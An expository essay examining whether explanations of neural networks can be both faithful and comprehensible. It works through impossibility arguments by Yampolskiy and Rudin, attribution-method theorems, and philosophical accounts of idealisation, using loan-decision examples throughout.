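# Can an explanation of a neural network be both faithful and comprehensible?

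## The claim that no explanation is both faithful and comprehensible

Some researchers hold that interpretability research, which tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs, can never fully succeed. They think any explanation that people can follow must leave out part of what the network does, because a complete one would be too much for anyone to follow. Roman Yampolskiy's *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) presents this as a pair of "impossibility results", a term mathematicians reserve for statements that have been proved. The claim also appears in public debate. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who calls explaining a black box impossible "by definition" and credits the point to the statistician Cynthia Rudin. The claim could be plausible, and even true, without being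 a theorem, and whether it is one depends on exactly how it is stated.

### Networks, behaviour and mechanism

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. The input might be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a question encoded as numbers, or the income and debts on a loan application. These numbers pass through a series of layers. In the simplest design, each layer consists of many units, and each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by factors called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing any negative result with zero. A training procedure adjusts the weights, example after example, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, while the intermediate results, called activations, change from one input to the next.

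Anyone who has a network's weights can compute every activation exactly for any input, but they lack an explanation of what the calculations are for.

A network's behaviour is the output it gives for each input, and its mechanism is the series of internal steps that leads from input to output. The same behaviour can come from different mechanisms. For example, one person multiplies 25 by 16 digit by digit with pencil and paper, while another sees that it equals 100 times 4. "She multiplies" is true of both people's behaviour, but "she multiplies digit by digit" is true only of the first person's mechanism. An explanation of a network is faithful if it is true of the network, so any claim of faithfulness has to specify whether it concerns the behaviour or the mechanism. An explanation is comprehensible if a person can follow it and use it to answer new questions about the network.

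Research on the mechanisms inside neural networks is called mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes it as reverse engineering what networks have learned into algorithms and concepts that humans can understand. Researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that they believe produces a particular behaviour. They test this by ablation, in which they remove a component's contribution, or replace it with an uninformative value such as its average, and see how the output changes.

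The most ambitious version of this work aims at a complete account of a network. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this was long the primary focus of the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Lindsey gives practical reasons, including a growing need to investigate misbehaviour by models already in use, so the move is not evidence that a complete account is impossible. If there were a theorem, the team would know whether the older aim is worth returning to.

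### Yampolskiy's two definitions

Yampolskiy defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions of an intelligent system in a way that is both 100% accurate and understandable to people. His example is a mortgage lender whose AI system uses a neural network to approve or reject applicants based on a hundred features. An explanation that listed every feature and weight would be of little use to the applicant, so the system names only the one or two most important features. But the other features also contributed, and the decision might have been different if the network had used only the top two.

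For example, suppose a system scores loan applications by adding up the contributions of 100 features, and approves any application with a score above zero. The two largest contributions, from income and years in the same job, are 3 and 2. The other 98 features subtract 0.06 each, or 5.88 together. The score is −0.88, so the system refuses the loan, even though both features that a short explanation would name counted in the applicant's favour.

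The example is a good warning against explanations that pick out a few top factors, but it doesn't rule out explanations that group factors together. If the 98 small features were separate debts, and the network added them up before doing anything else with them, then "the applicant's debts together outweighed income and job history" would be a short and accurate account of how the network reached its answer. Because the lender is imaginary, experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks group features in ways that people can name.

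Yampolskiy argues that a system with billions of weights must either simplify its explanation and lose accuracy or report everything exactly, in which case the report "is just a copy" of the trained network. Rewriting the network as one enormous tree of "if" statements would not make it understandable, even though each line would be readable.

Yampolskiy's companion notion, incomprehensibility, is that no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions. The argument for it rests partly on human limits. Short-term memory holds about seven items, and nobody could understand a concept that required an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever tested that high.

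The rest of Yampolskiy's case is more formal and includes a counting argument from data compression and an argument from mathematical logic. The argument from logic treats an ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that the decision is correct. For example, a chess program can justify giving up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent system of axioms is strong enough for arithmetic, and a machine can list the axioms, some true statements have no proof in that system. Yampolskiy compares decisions to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation.

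The argument depends on the matching, and Yampolskiy grants that the matching need not preserve what the decisions are about. A statement such as "This network refuses this application" can be proved despite Gödel's theorem, because running the network is a finite calculation and the written-out calculation is the proof. There may well be no proof that the refusal was the right decision, but that is a separate claim. The twelve-move checkmate justifies the queen sacrifice but does not explain how the program chose it, and a program can find a good move by a flawed method. Gödel's theorem may therefore limit justifications, but it does not follow that it limits accounts of a network's mechanism.

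### The argument in four premises

Without the logic, and with the mortgage lender as a guide, the general argument comes down to four premises:

1. A comprehensible explanation must be short.
2. A faithful explanation must reproduce everything the model does.
3. What capable models do has no short description.
4. What shortening removes is the reasoning itself, not incidental detail.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that no explanation is both faithful and comprehensible. If a faithful explanation has to reproduce everything the model does, and no short explanation can do that, then a faithful explanation is long, and a long explanation is not comprehensible. The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion is milder than it sounds, because by this standard an explanation that is wrong on one input in a million is unfaithful, and so is one that somebody made up. The first three premises therefore show only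 that a comprehensible explanation leaves something out. Premise 4 adds that it leaves out the model's real reasons, which would make comprehensible explanations worthless.

The argument for brevity is that people have limited memory and patience. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, also treat brevity as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be interpretable.

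In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) defend the demand that an explanation reproduce everything. They write that the only perfectly correct explanation of a decision is the whole computation that produced it, or something equivalent, on the principle "I did it, because of how I did it". This demand concerns the mechanism behind a single decision. One could also demand that an explanation reproduce the model's behaviour on all inputs, regardless of mechanism. "Everything the model does" covers both readings, but the argument works only if it keeps to one of them throughout. A proof that a model's behaviour has no short description does not show that the steps behind one decision have none.

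The idea that capable models have no short description is appealing largely because the models are so big. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott find it "unlikely" that terabytes of weights could be reduced to a paragraph of explanation, but they don't prove that it's impossible.

Premise 4 gets the least argument, perhaps because examples like the mortgage make it feel obvious, but it is not obvious in general. Saying that a pocket calculator adds column by column and carries the tens leaves out the voltage on every transistor, but if the calculator works that way, the description leaves out nothing about its method of adding. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) goes further than the premise requires, concluding that in a large language model, a network trained on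 text, "the valuable part is precisely identical to the unexplainable part". The same paper contrasts this with an earlier theorem that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must fail on some inputs. The theorem is much weaker, because an explanation could fail on a handful of odd inputs and still describe the reasoning correctly on all the others. Hendrycks and Hiscott remark that the existence of specific, human-graspable processes behind an AI's reasoning is "just that: an assumption". They are right until somebody finds such processes in a particular network, but it is also an assumption that the processes are absent.

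### How much the claim covers

People who say that faithful explanations cannot be comprehensible may be making any of three claims, each of which would take quite different evidence or arguments to prove or refute.

| Claim | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Some models have no explanation that is both faithful and comprehensible | One model that provably has none | A demonstration that every model has one |
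| No capable model has such an explanation | An argument that covers every capable model | One capable model with a complete account that people can follow |
| No explanation of anything in a capable model is both | An argument that covers every part and every behaviour of every capable model | One faithful, comprehensible explanation of one thing in one capable model |

Yampolskiy's definitions belong in the top row. They refer to "certain decisions", and he writes in the abstract that advanced AIs could not accurately explain "some" of theirs. Narrow systems are exempt. The 2019 paper counts programs that play tic-tac-toe as both explainable and comprehensible, and places AI systems on a spectrum from these programs to completely unexplainable systems. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) calls a tic-tac-toe program "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe".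 The exemption is consistent with the definitions, which are about superintelligent systems in unrestricted domains.

The 2019 paper, however, concludes, "A non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable". This is the claim in the bottom row of the table, or a stronger one, since it is not limited to capable models. Nothing earlier in the paper supports it. The formal arguments start from the facts that some integers cannot be compressed and some conjectures have no proof, and a conclusion about all explanations does not follow from premises about some cases. The chess example is even evidence against the conclusion. If the opponent's replies are forced, a twelve-move checkmate is an accurate explanation by Yampolskiy's own standard, it is hardly trivial, and a strong player can follow it.

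### What a proof would need

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's distinction between two uses of the word "impossible". It can refer to a mathematical proof from stated axioms, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that." Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts are of the second kind, and they don't claim to have a proof, whereas Yampolskiy aims to give one.

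Brcic and Yampolskiy describe an impossibility theorem as a demonstration that a problem "cannot be solved as described in the claim". The claim must therefore describe the problem precisely enough for there to be something definite to prove. For explanations of neural networks, it must define "faithful" and "comprehensible" and specify the class of models. The proof must also apply to the trained, useful networks that people care about, not only to networks constructed to be hard to explain.

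The 2019 results do not meet that standard, as Yampolskiy himself acknowledges in the 2021 survey with Brcic. The survey lists several dozen impossibility results and marks whether each has a proof. It marks unexplainability and incomprehensibility, in their 2019 form, as having none. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that both results treat an explanation as a proof, that neither specifies what accuracy is measured against, and that understanding is only vaguely defined, as the checking of proofs. They do list a related theorem by Arthur Charlesworth as proven. It defines comprehending a system as producing correct proofs about it, and shows that an agent cannot comprehend itself in this sense. The theorem does not cover what a human can learn about a network.

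In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) develop an informal conjecture about explanations of single predictions into a theorem. The conjecture is that a model can have useful explanations of this kind for all its predictions only if the model is already simple. To define "useful", they imagine a user who knows only that the model belongs to some class, such as decision trees. After seeing one prediction, the user rules out every member of the class that would have predicted something else. After seeing the explanation, the user also rules out every member that would have received a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if this second step narrows down how the model might behave elsewhere. That is, on a random sample of inputs, there must be some chance that the remaining candidates can produce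 fewer patterns of answers than they could before the explanation.

This definition makes it possible to prove when an explanation is informative. One common method reports the gradient, which is how steeply the output rises or falls as each feature changes slightly. If the user knows only that the model is a differentiable function, the gradient is uninformative, because such a function can have any slope at one point and bend away arbitrarily sharply right next to it. If there is also a low enough limit on the function's slopes and curvature, the gradient becomes informative. The same pattern holds for several other popular methods, for instance on decision trees with and without a depth limit. The abstract for a forthcoming talk by Ulrike von Luxburg, one of the paper's senior authors, questions whether such explanations can serve legal purposes when the model is complex (*Why informative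 explanations only exist for simple functions*, NeurIPS, 2026).

The proofs of this result use defined terms and apply to stated classes of models, so its scope is limited. It covers particular methods for explaining single predictions made from tables of features, like the mortgage lender's. It has no bearing on circuits, because the user in the set-up never looks inside the model. Suzuki and Wang's theorem covers a much broader range of systems, but it also concerns behaviour, and it applies only to explanations that capture all of that behaviour.

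## What a faithful explanation has to preserve

Premise 2 is that a faithful explanation must reproduce everything the model does. Whether that is a fair demand depends on what "faithful" means, and researchers use the word in more than one sense, sometimes within a single paper. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) first describes faithful explanations as "true to the model's behavior" and later as accurate reflections of the model's logic. These descriptions differ because an explanation can match a model's behavior without accurately reflecting its logic.

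### One loan model, three descriptions

Suppose a bank's network receives three numbers for each applicant: monthly income, monthly debt payments, and days overdrawn in the past year. It multiplies the income by 0.4, subtracts the result from the debt payments, and refuses the loan if the difference is positive. The number of days overdrawn has a weight of zero, so it never affects the decision. Of the last 1,000 applicants, the network refused 300, who happened to be the only ones who had overdrawn their accounts. An analyst who saw only the applications and the decisions might conclude that the network refuses anyone with an overdraft, and this rule would match all 1,000 decisions.

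The rule is wrong about a new applicant who earns £3,000, pays £1,500 towards debts and has never had an overdraft. The payments exceed the £1,200 limit, so the network refuses the application, while the rule would approve it. The rule also gives the wrong reason for the 300 refusals it gets right.

A second analyst might say that the network divides payments by income and refuses when the result is above 0.4. This is wrong, because the network subtracts instead of dividing. But no decision could reveal the mistake, since both methods give the same answer for any positive income.

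| Description of the network | Matches the 1,000 past decisions | Matches the decision for every possible applicant | True of the internal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| It refuses people with overdrafts | Yes | No | No |
| It divides payments by income and refuses above 0.4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| It compares payments with 40% of income | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third description is true because it is vaguer than the second. It leaves out how the network makes the comparison but keeps the reason for the decision. For networks whose steps nobody knows in advance, the theory of causal abstraction uses the effects of changing internal steps to define when a simpler account is true of the mechanism.

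An explanation can also cover more or less of what the network does: its decisions on all possible inputs, on the inputs it is likely to receive, on one kind of task, or on a single application. If the network also set interest rates, a perfect account of its refusals would leave out the rates and still be true. The applicant with the £1,500 payments needs even less, because the whole reason for that refusal is that the payments are above 40% of the applicant's income.

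An explanation can be more or less exact. Suppose the network also added a penny to the payments for each day overdrawn. A full year of overdrafts would add £3.65 to the total, so "it refuses when payments exceed 40% of income" would be wrong only about applicants less than £3.65 below the limit. Researchers can score numerically how closely an explanation matches a network, but premise 2 requires a perfect match on every input.

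All of these claims are about the network, not borrowers. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model would not show how the world works, because a model can predict outcomes in a way that has nothing to do with their causes. They apply this argument to circuits too, which reveal more than lists of important features do, but only about the network. So a faithful explanation need not make sense as economics, and if the bank's network had learned to refuse people for a silly reason, a faithful explanation would include that reason.

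### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for something close to premise 2. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates most of the black box's behaviour, and writes that such explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation were completely faithful to what the original model computes, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original.

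Two programs can be equal as functions, meaning they give the same output for every input, or equal as texts, meaning they match line by line. Complete faithfulness to behaviour requires only equality as functions, and programs that are equal in this sense can differ enormously in length. For example, a network might have 1,000 identical units, each of which computes the amount by which payments exceed 40% of income, or zero if they don't, and supplies a thousandth of the final total. This network has 3,000 weights, but for every applicant it gives the same decision as the rule "refuse when payments exceed 40% of income". The rule is also true of the mechanism, since every unit makes that comparison.

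The example shows that a completely faithful explanation can be shorter than the model. Rudin's argument that it must be as long as the model therefore also depends on premise 3, that the model has no short equivalent. No bank would build its network this way, and the example is not evidence that trained networks have short equivalents.

Rudin anticipates such cases and says that the original model would then have been interpretable. This is consistent with her definition of one kind of black box as "a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend". Under this definition, no account of a black box's behaviour can be both exact and comprehensible, and in that sense the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril was right to call this impossible "by definition". But the definition doesn't establish which networks are black boxes. Showing that a particular network is one requires showing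 that its function has no description that people can understand, and a large number of weights is not enough to show that.

An explanation can make the model unnecessary and still be a good explanation. A bank might discover the 40% rule only by training a network and studying it, and could then keep the rule and delete the network. This would fit Rudin's main recommendation, which is to use interpretable models for serious decisions. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin reports that three short rules about age, sex and past offences predict arrests equally well. These rules could replace COMPAS, but they don't explain it, because two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about many individuals.

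Rudin also objects on practical grounds that nobody can trust an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time, because it is wrong the other 10%. This is a good reason for distrust when the user doesn't know where the errors are. If the bank knew that all the errors concerned self-employed applicants, it could safely use the explanation for everyone else.

Rudin's most damaging point is that an explanation, like the overdraft rule, can match almost every decision and still use completely different features from the model. Rudin thinks this happened in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. The linear model used race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, and Rudin argues that COMPAS may well depend on race only through them. A higher rate of agreement between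 the linear model and COMPAS would not have settled the dispute, which was about how COMPAS computes its scores.

Choosing an interpretable model from the start does not always avoid the problem. Madsen and colleagues point out that many such models are only partly interpretable. Some networks, for instance, answer a question by writing a readable program, with steps such as "find", "filter" and "find the largest number". Each step is a neural network, and there is little guarantee that it does what its name suggests.

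### Explanations that simplify on purpose

Philosophers of science have long debated whether an explanation may contain falsehoods. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2020) describes the traditional view that both the explanation and the thing it explains must be true. Yet physicists explain how the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas are related with the ideal gas law, which treats gas molecules as if they did not interact, although they do. Philosophers call such a deliberate falsehood an idealisation.

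Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses idealisation to answer what he calls the rationalisation objection. Critics argue that explanation models give no significant understanding of a black box because they compute something different from it and match it imperfectly. Fleisher accepts that the models have these flaws but rejects the conclusion, because the ideal gas law also works differently from real gases and matches them imperfectly, yet still helps us understand them.

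His main example is LIME, a feature attribution method, which means that it scores each feature of an input for its contribution to the output. To explain a refused loan, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the network on each one, and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in the sum become the scores. The network may compute nothing like a weighted sum. Still, LIME once gave a true and useful explanation by revealing that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

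According to Fleisher, idealisations make a model simple enough to follow, mark some factors as unimportant by setting their influence to zero, and isolate one causal pattern among many. Fleisher finds all three benefits in LIME. Isolating a pattern can involve drastic falsehoods. To explain why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours, biologists use a model with an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions remove real influences on evolution so that the long-term benefit of sharing is easier to see.

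These benefits are not enough to separate good simplifications from bad ones, as Fleisher admits, since a plainly false model can be simple too. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood itself is not the problem but doubts that current methods idealise successfully. In her view, the ideal gas law succeeds because at low pressure and high temperature the molecular interactions it leaves out make almost no difference to the result. She contrasts it with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads travels only five kilometres, while letting nitrogen from farms travel much further. This attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption.

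Sullivan turns this into tests for explanations. The "map" rule requires the explanation and the model to give the same output for every input. Under the "elimination" rule, removing input features that the explanation treats as irrelevant must not change the model's decision. Each rule has a weaker version that must hold only with a probability above some threshold.

The overdraft rule passes the map test on the 1,000 past applicants but fails elimination. It treats income and payments as irrelevant, yet replacing them with the values of a typical approved applicant makes the network approve everybody, which changes 300 decisions. The 40% rule passes both tests on all inputs. If the network adds its penny per day, the 40% rule strictly speaking fails, but only for applicants within £3.65 of the limit. Ignoring the overdraft in that network is therefore the same kind of idealisation as ignoring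 collisions between molecules, whereas the overdraft rule ignores income and payments, which determine the decision.

LIME and SHAP, another popular attribution method, do poorly by these standards. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method approached 85% agreement with the black box and LIME often scored lower. She knew of no experiment that tests elimination directly, but other researchers had hidden a model's most important feature from both methods. This is a serious problem for LIME and SHAP, but it doesn't affect Fleisher's point of principle. Sullivan's tests are also limited, because both examine only inputs and outputs. The description of the network as dividing payments by income passes them perfectly.

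Some researchers only require an explanation to match the network's behaviour. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) borrows from constructive empiricism, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a good theory must fit what we can observe but need not be literally true of what we can't. That standard is sensible for an outsider who can only send applications to a company's secret model, but less compelling for anyone who has the weights, since they can observe every intermediate step.

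Premise 2 is therefore false as a general requirement. An explanation has to preserve whatever makes a difference to the thing it explains, over the range it claims to cover. Some purposes do require exactness on all inputs. For example, a regulator who wants to know that the network never uses overdrafts needs a rule that is always right. Even then, the explanation can be simpler than a copy of the model, since "The overdraft has a weight of zero" is short and exactly true for every applicant.

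### True but uninformative

An explanation can also be true but useless. Günther and colleagues give the example of an explanation that only repeats the prediction, such as saying that the network refused you because its output was a refusal. A description of the mechanism can be useless in the same way, since "the network multiplied and added some numbers" is true of every decision it makes. Günther and colleagues therefore ask whether an explanation narrows down how the model might behave elsewhere. They quantify this using Rademacher complexity, which measures how flexible a set of functions is.

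To calculate it, pick n applicants at random and flip a coin for each, with heads counting as +1 and tails as −1. Then search the set for the function whose outputs agree best with the coins. The complexity is the average agreement over many repetitions:

Rₙ(F) = average of [ the largest value, over all f in F, of (σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)) / n ]

Here F is the set of functions, the x's are the applicants and the σ's are the coin flips. The formula uses a supremum, or least upper bound, in case there is no largest value. Suppose outputs lie between −1 for a firm refusal and +1 for a firm approval, and there are two applicants. If F contains every possible function, one of them always matches both coins, so the complexity is 1. If F contains a single function, it agrees and disagrees with the coins equally often, so the complexity is 0. If F contains only functions that give everyone the same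 score, one of them matches perfectly when the coins agree, but they all score zero when the coins differ, so the complexity is ½.

An explanation is informative if the functions that fit both the decision and the explanation have strictly lower complexity than the functions that fit the decision alone. The results depend heavily on what the user already knows about the model.

| Method | What it reports | Not informative for | Informative for |
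|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How steeply the output changes with each feature | All differentiable functions | Functions with limits on their slopes and on how fast the slopes change |
| SHAP | Each feature's share of the output | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a depth limit |
| Anchor | A range of inputs that mostly get the same decision | Trees of any depth, if the range has exceptions | Trees of any depth, if the range has no exceptions; trees with a depth limit in either case |
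| Counterfactual | A changed input that gets the opposite decision | Trees of any depth and all continuous functions, if the change need not be the smallest | The same functions, if the change is the smallest possible |

The proof for gradients is to take the function that best matches the coins and bend it in a tiny region around the explained applicant, so that it has the reported slope there. If the region contains none of the randomly chosen applicants, the function still matches the coins just as well. The explanation therefore rules out some functions without making the remaining set less flexible. This holds even if the user knows that the model stays very close to a straight line, because a ripple of tiny height can have any slope.

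SHAP does no better, even though it uses inputs beyond the applicant's immediate surroundings. It compares the model's average output when a feature has its actual value with the average when the feature varies, over all combinations of the other features. The scores depend only on the overall average and on inputs that share at least one value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can match the coins in tiny regions that avoid all those inputs, then use the rest of the space to reproduce the original SHAP scores, whatever they were.

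The same is true of models that add up a separate tree for each feature, if the trees can have any depth. For these models, SHAP recovers exactly what each feature contributed, relative to its average contribution. So the scores are correct but, in this sense, give the user no information about other applicants.

The user can get information either by knowing more about the model or by receiving more with the explanation. For instance, a developer could report the gradient together with a guarantee that it changes only slowly within a certain distance of the applicant. The gradient is then informative to a user who also knows a limit on the model's slopes, but it would not be without the guarantee. Anchors without exceptions and smallest-change counterfactuals are similarly informative because both describe a whole region. For example, the anchor "Everyone with an income above £3,000 and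 payments below £1,000 gets a loan" gives the decision for many people. Practical counterfactual algorithms usually look for some nearby input with a different outcome, so they guarantee nothing about a whole region.

These last two results matter for the conjecture that Günther and colleagues set out to prove, that only simple models have useful explanations for all their predictions. The definition of "informative" does not by itself imply the conjecture, because a decision tree can be arbitrarily deep and still have an exception-free anchor for each of its predictions. Günther and colleagues prove the narrower result that particular methods fail on particular classes of functions. The definition also sets no minimum amount of information, so an anchor that covers one applicant in a billion counts as informative, whether or not anyone could use it.

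### Feature attributions and guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study the more specific question of whether a user can tell from an attribution how the output would change if a feature changed. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output over some comparison group. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a comparison input to the actual one.

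If a network scores applicants on income alone, and one applicant scores 0.6 when the average is 0.4, a complete method must attribute +0.2 to income. The attribution is the same whether the network's score rises or falls with income around the applicant's level, as long as the applicant's score and the average stay the same. The applicant therefore can't tell from the attribution whether a higher income would help. Linearity extends the argument to networks with more inputs, because a function that ignores the other features is a sum in which their terms are zero.

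Suppose a user has only the attribution and wants to tell networks in which the output rises from those in which it falls. Consider the user's lowest chance of recognising any rising network and lowest chance of recognising any falling one. According to the theorem, these two chances add up to at most 1, which the user could match by tossing a coin, with a ½ chance of being right in each case. The theorem assumes that the class of models can represent functions made of joined straight pieces, as common neural networks can, and that the comparison group includes inputs some distance away from the applicant.

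This is a worst-case result, and attributions might work better on networks trained in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods such as the gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was about as good as chance on images.

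The gradient's success is compatible with the results of Günther and colleagues because the two papers evaluate it for different uses. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is perfectly reliable for predicting the effect of sufficiently small changes to the input. Without further assumptions, the user can't rely on it to predict how the network behaves on inputs further away.

Bilodeau and colleagues also offer a remedy, which is to test the model on many altered inputs. Suppose a network's output can't change faster than its input, and the user wants to know whether changing ten pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. With about 20,000 runs, the user can detect such a sensitivity more than 90% of the time and will never get a false alarm. They conclude that "the goals of interpretability are not impossible to achieve", though the number of runs needed grows exponentially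 with the number of features.

Some complaints about attributions concern the world instead of the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization*, for example, objects that popular methods give importance to features with no statistical connection to what the model predicts. Suppose a network uses payslips to predict whether loan applicants will repay, and December payslips include a Christmas bonus. The month is unrelated to repayment, but the network can use it to subtract the bonus and estimate normal income more accurately. An attribution that gives the month some importance is then correct about the network, though misleading about borrowers.

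Neither the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues nor the results of Günther and colleagues apply to accounts of mechanism, because in both cases the user tries to identify the model's function from a summary of one decision, without looking inside the model. Two networks that always give the same output compute the same function, so a network that subtracts and a network that divides count as one candidate if their outputs always match. A person who opened the 3,000-weight network and found 1,000 copies of the same comparison would know its decision for every applicant. Only one candidate function would remain, and a set containing one function has a Rademacher complexity of zero.

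## What makes an explanation comprehensible

Premise 1 is that a comprehensible explanation must be short. Length is easy to define and measure, and Suzuki and Wang's theorem uses it as a stand-in for comprehensibility. But people who call an explanation comprehensible may mean that it is short enough to read, that a reader can follow it step by step, that it uses only concepts the reader knows, or that the reader can use it to answer new questions about the network.

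The last of these is the easiest to test. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two kinds of test. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the model's output and predicts what it would be for an altered input. A borrower who wonders whether paying off a credit card would get the loan approved is asking a counterfactual question.

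### Short explanations that do not help

Multiplying 12345679 by 36 gives 444444444. Anyone can confirm this by long multiplication, but the working doesn't show why the answer is all fours, and it doesn't help with 12345679 × 63. Dowek (2023), in *Explanation*, gives a better account, which is that 12345679 × 9 is 111111111 and 36 is 4 × 9. The same reasoning shows that multiplying by 63, which is 7 × 9, gives nine sevens. Dowek proposes that an explanation must prove a general statement, without going through the cases one by one, and then apply it to the case in question. By this standard, a printout of one applicant's calculation doesn't explain why a bank refused them, but the statement "the bank refuses everyone without a guarantor" does.

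A short explanation can also use terms the reader doesn't understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that a zip file is a compressed document but is no easier to understand. In an example from *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020), an explanation of how a network classifies breast scans mentions a variable *v*, which means nothing to the reader. Replacing *v* with "radiologically white tissue" makes the explanation longer but clearer.

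Some short, clear explanations are still hard to use. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that change colour in steps according to a fixed rule. In the automaton known as rule 30, a cell is black in the next row if exactly one of two things is true now: its left neighbour is black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is black. This rule describes the mechanism completely. Yet if the first row has a single black cell, there may be no better way to find the colour at that position in the millionth row than to work through all the rows before it. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no shortcut gives its result with much less work than running it.

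Wolfram (2024), in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, applies this idea to machine learning, using grids in which each cell follows one of two simple rules. Training changes the rule in one cell at random and keeps the change if the result gets no worse. One goal was a pattern that dies out after exactly 50 steps. Training reached it easily, but most of the resulting grids were complicated arrangements that happened to work. A person can get the same result by using the second rule in just one well-chosen cell, but training normally misses this solution. Wolfram concludes that machine learning selects complicated processes that happen to give the right results. People can trace every step of such a process but shouldn't expect a "global human-level explanation". He also thinks that restricting machine learning to understandable processes would make it much less powerful.

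The grids are good evidence that a simple behaviour can have a messy mechanism, but weaker evidence about large neural networks. Wolfram judges the processes irreducible because they look complicated, without proving it. Surviving for exactly 50 steps is an arbitrary goal, whereas language and photographs are full of regularities that a network can learn. Wolfram also expects irreducible systems to contain "pockets of computational reducibility", though perhaps not where people would find them useful. Irreducibility only rules out computing the output faster than the network does, and an explanation need not do that, just as a person who understands long division still has to do the division.

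### Long explanations that do help

The string "01" written out a million times fills more than 600 pages, at 3,000 characters a page, but it is easy to understand. The 1,000,001st character must be 0, because every odd-numbered character is. A defender of premise 1 could reply that the string has a short version, "write 01 a million times", and that only the shortest version counts. Mathematicians call the length of the shortest version the string's Kolmogorov complexity.

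However, some explanations have no short version and are still easy to use. Suppose a bank's network has memorised a separate debt limit for each of 10,000 postcodes, and the limits follow no pattern. An exact explanation has to list them all, but a clerk who wants to predict one decision needs only one line. The clerk can also tell an applicant whether moving to another postcode would change the decision. Finding the region with the strictest limits on average would require the whole list, but a spreadsheet could do this in seconds.

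Most long explanations are harder to understand than lists because their parts depend on one another. Mathematicians deal with this by dividing long proofs into lemmas, smaller results that the main proof uses. After checking a lemma, a reader needs to remember only what it states, and so can check the entire proof without holding it all in mind.

A similar hierarchy could get around the seven-item limit on short-term memory that Yampolskiy cites. The first page of an explanation would divide a network into seven parts, each part would have its own page dividing it into seven more, and so on. Eleven levels are enough for a billion weights, so a reader could reach any single weight in eleven pages, even though the whole explanation would run to more than a hundred million. This works only if a brief summary of each part is enough to understand its role in the rest. If the effect of one part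 depends on details of hundreds of others, the reader has to keep looking them up and soon gets lost. Only experiments can show how neatly trained networks divide into such parts.

Software can search a long explanation, draw diagrams of it and do the calculations. But if we allowed every use of software, the network would be its own explanation, since anyone can type in an input and read the output. A reasonable limit is that software may carry out only steps the reader already understands. The four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ, is a borderline case. Its 1976 proof reduces all possible maps to 1,482, which a computer checked. A mathematician can understand what the computer was checking, but Dowek doesn't count the proof as an explanation, because 1,482 separate successes look like a coincidence that needs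 explaining.

An explanation therefore need not be short to be comprehensible, and being short is not enough. The reader must be able to get from a question to its answer in a few steps that they can grasp. This weakens the four-premise argument, because a network with no short description might still have a long, well-organised one. A proof that nobody could understand the network would have to rule out that possibility too.

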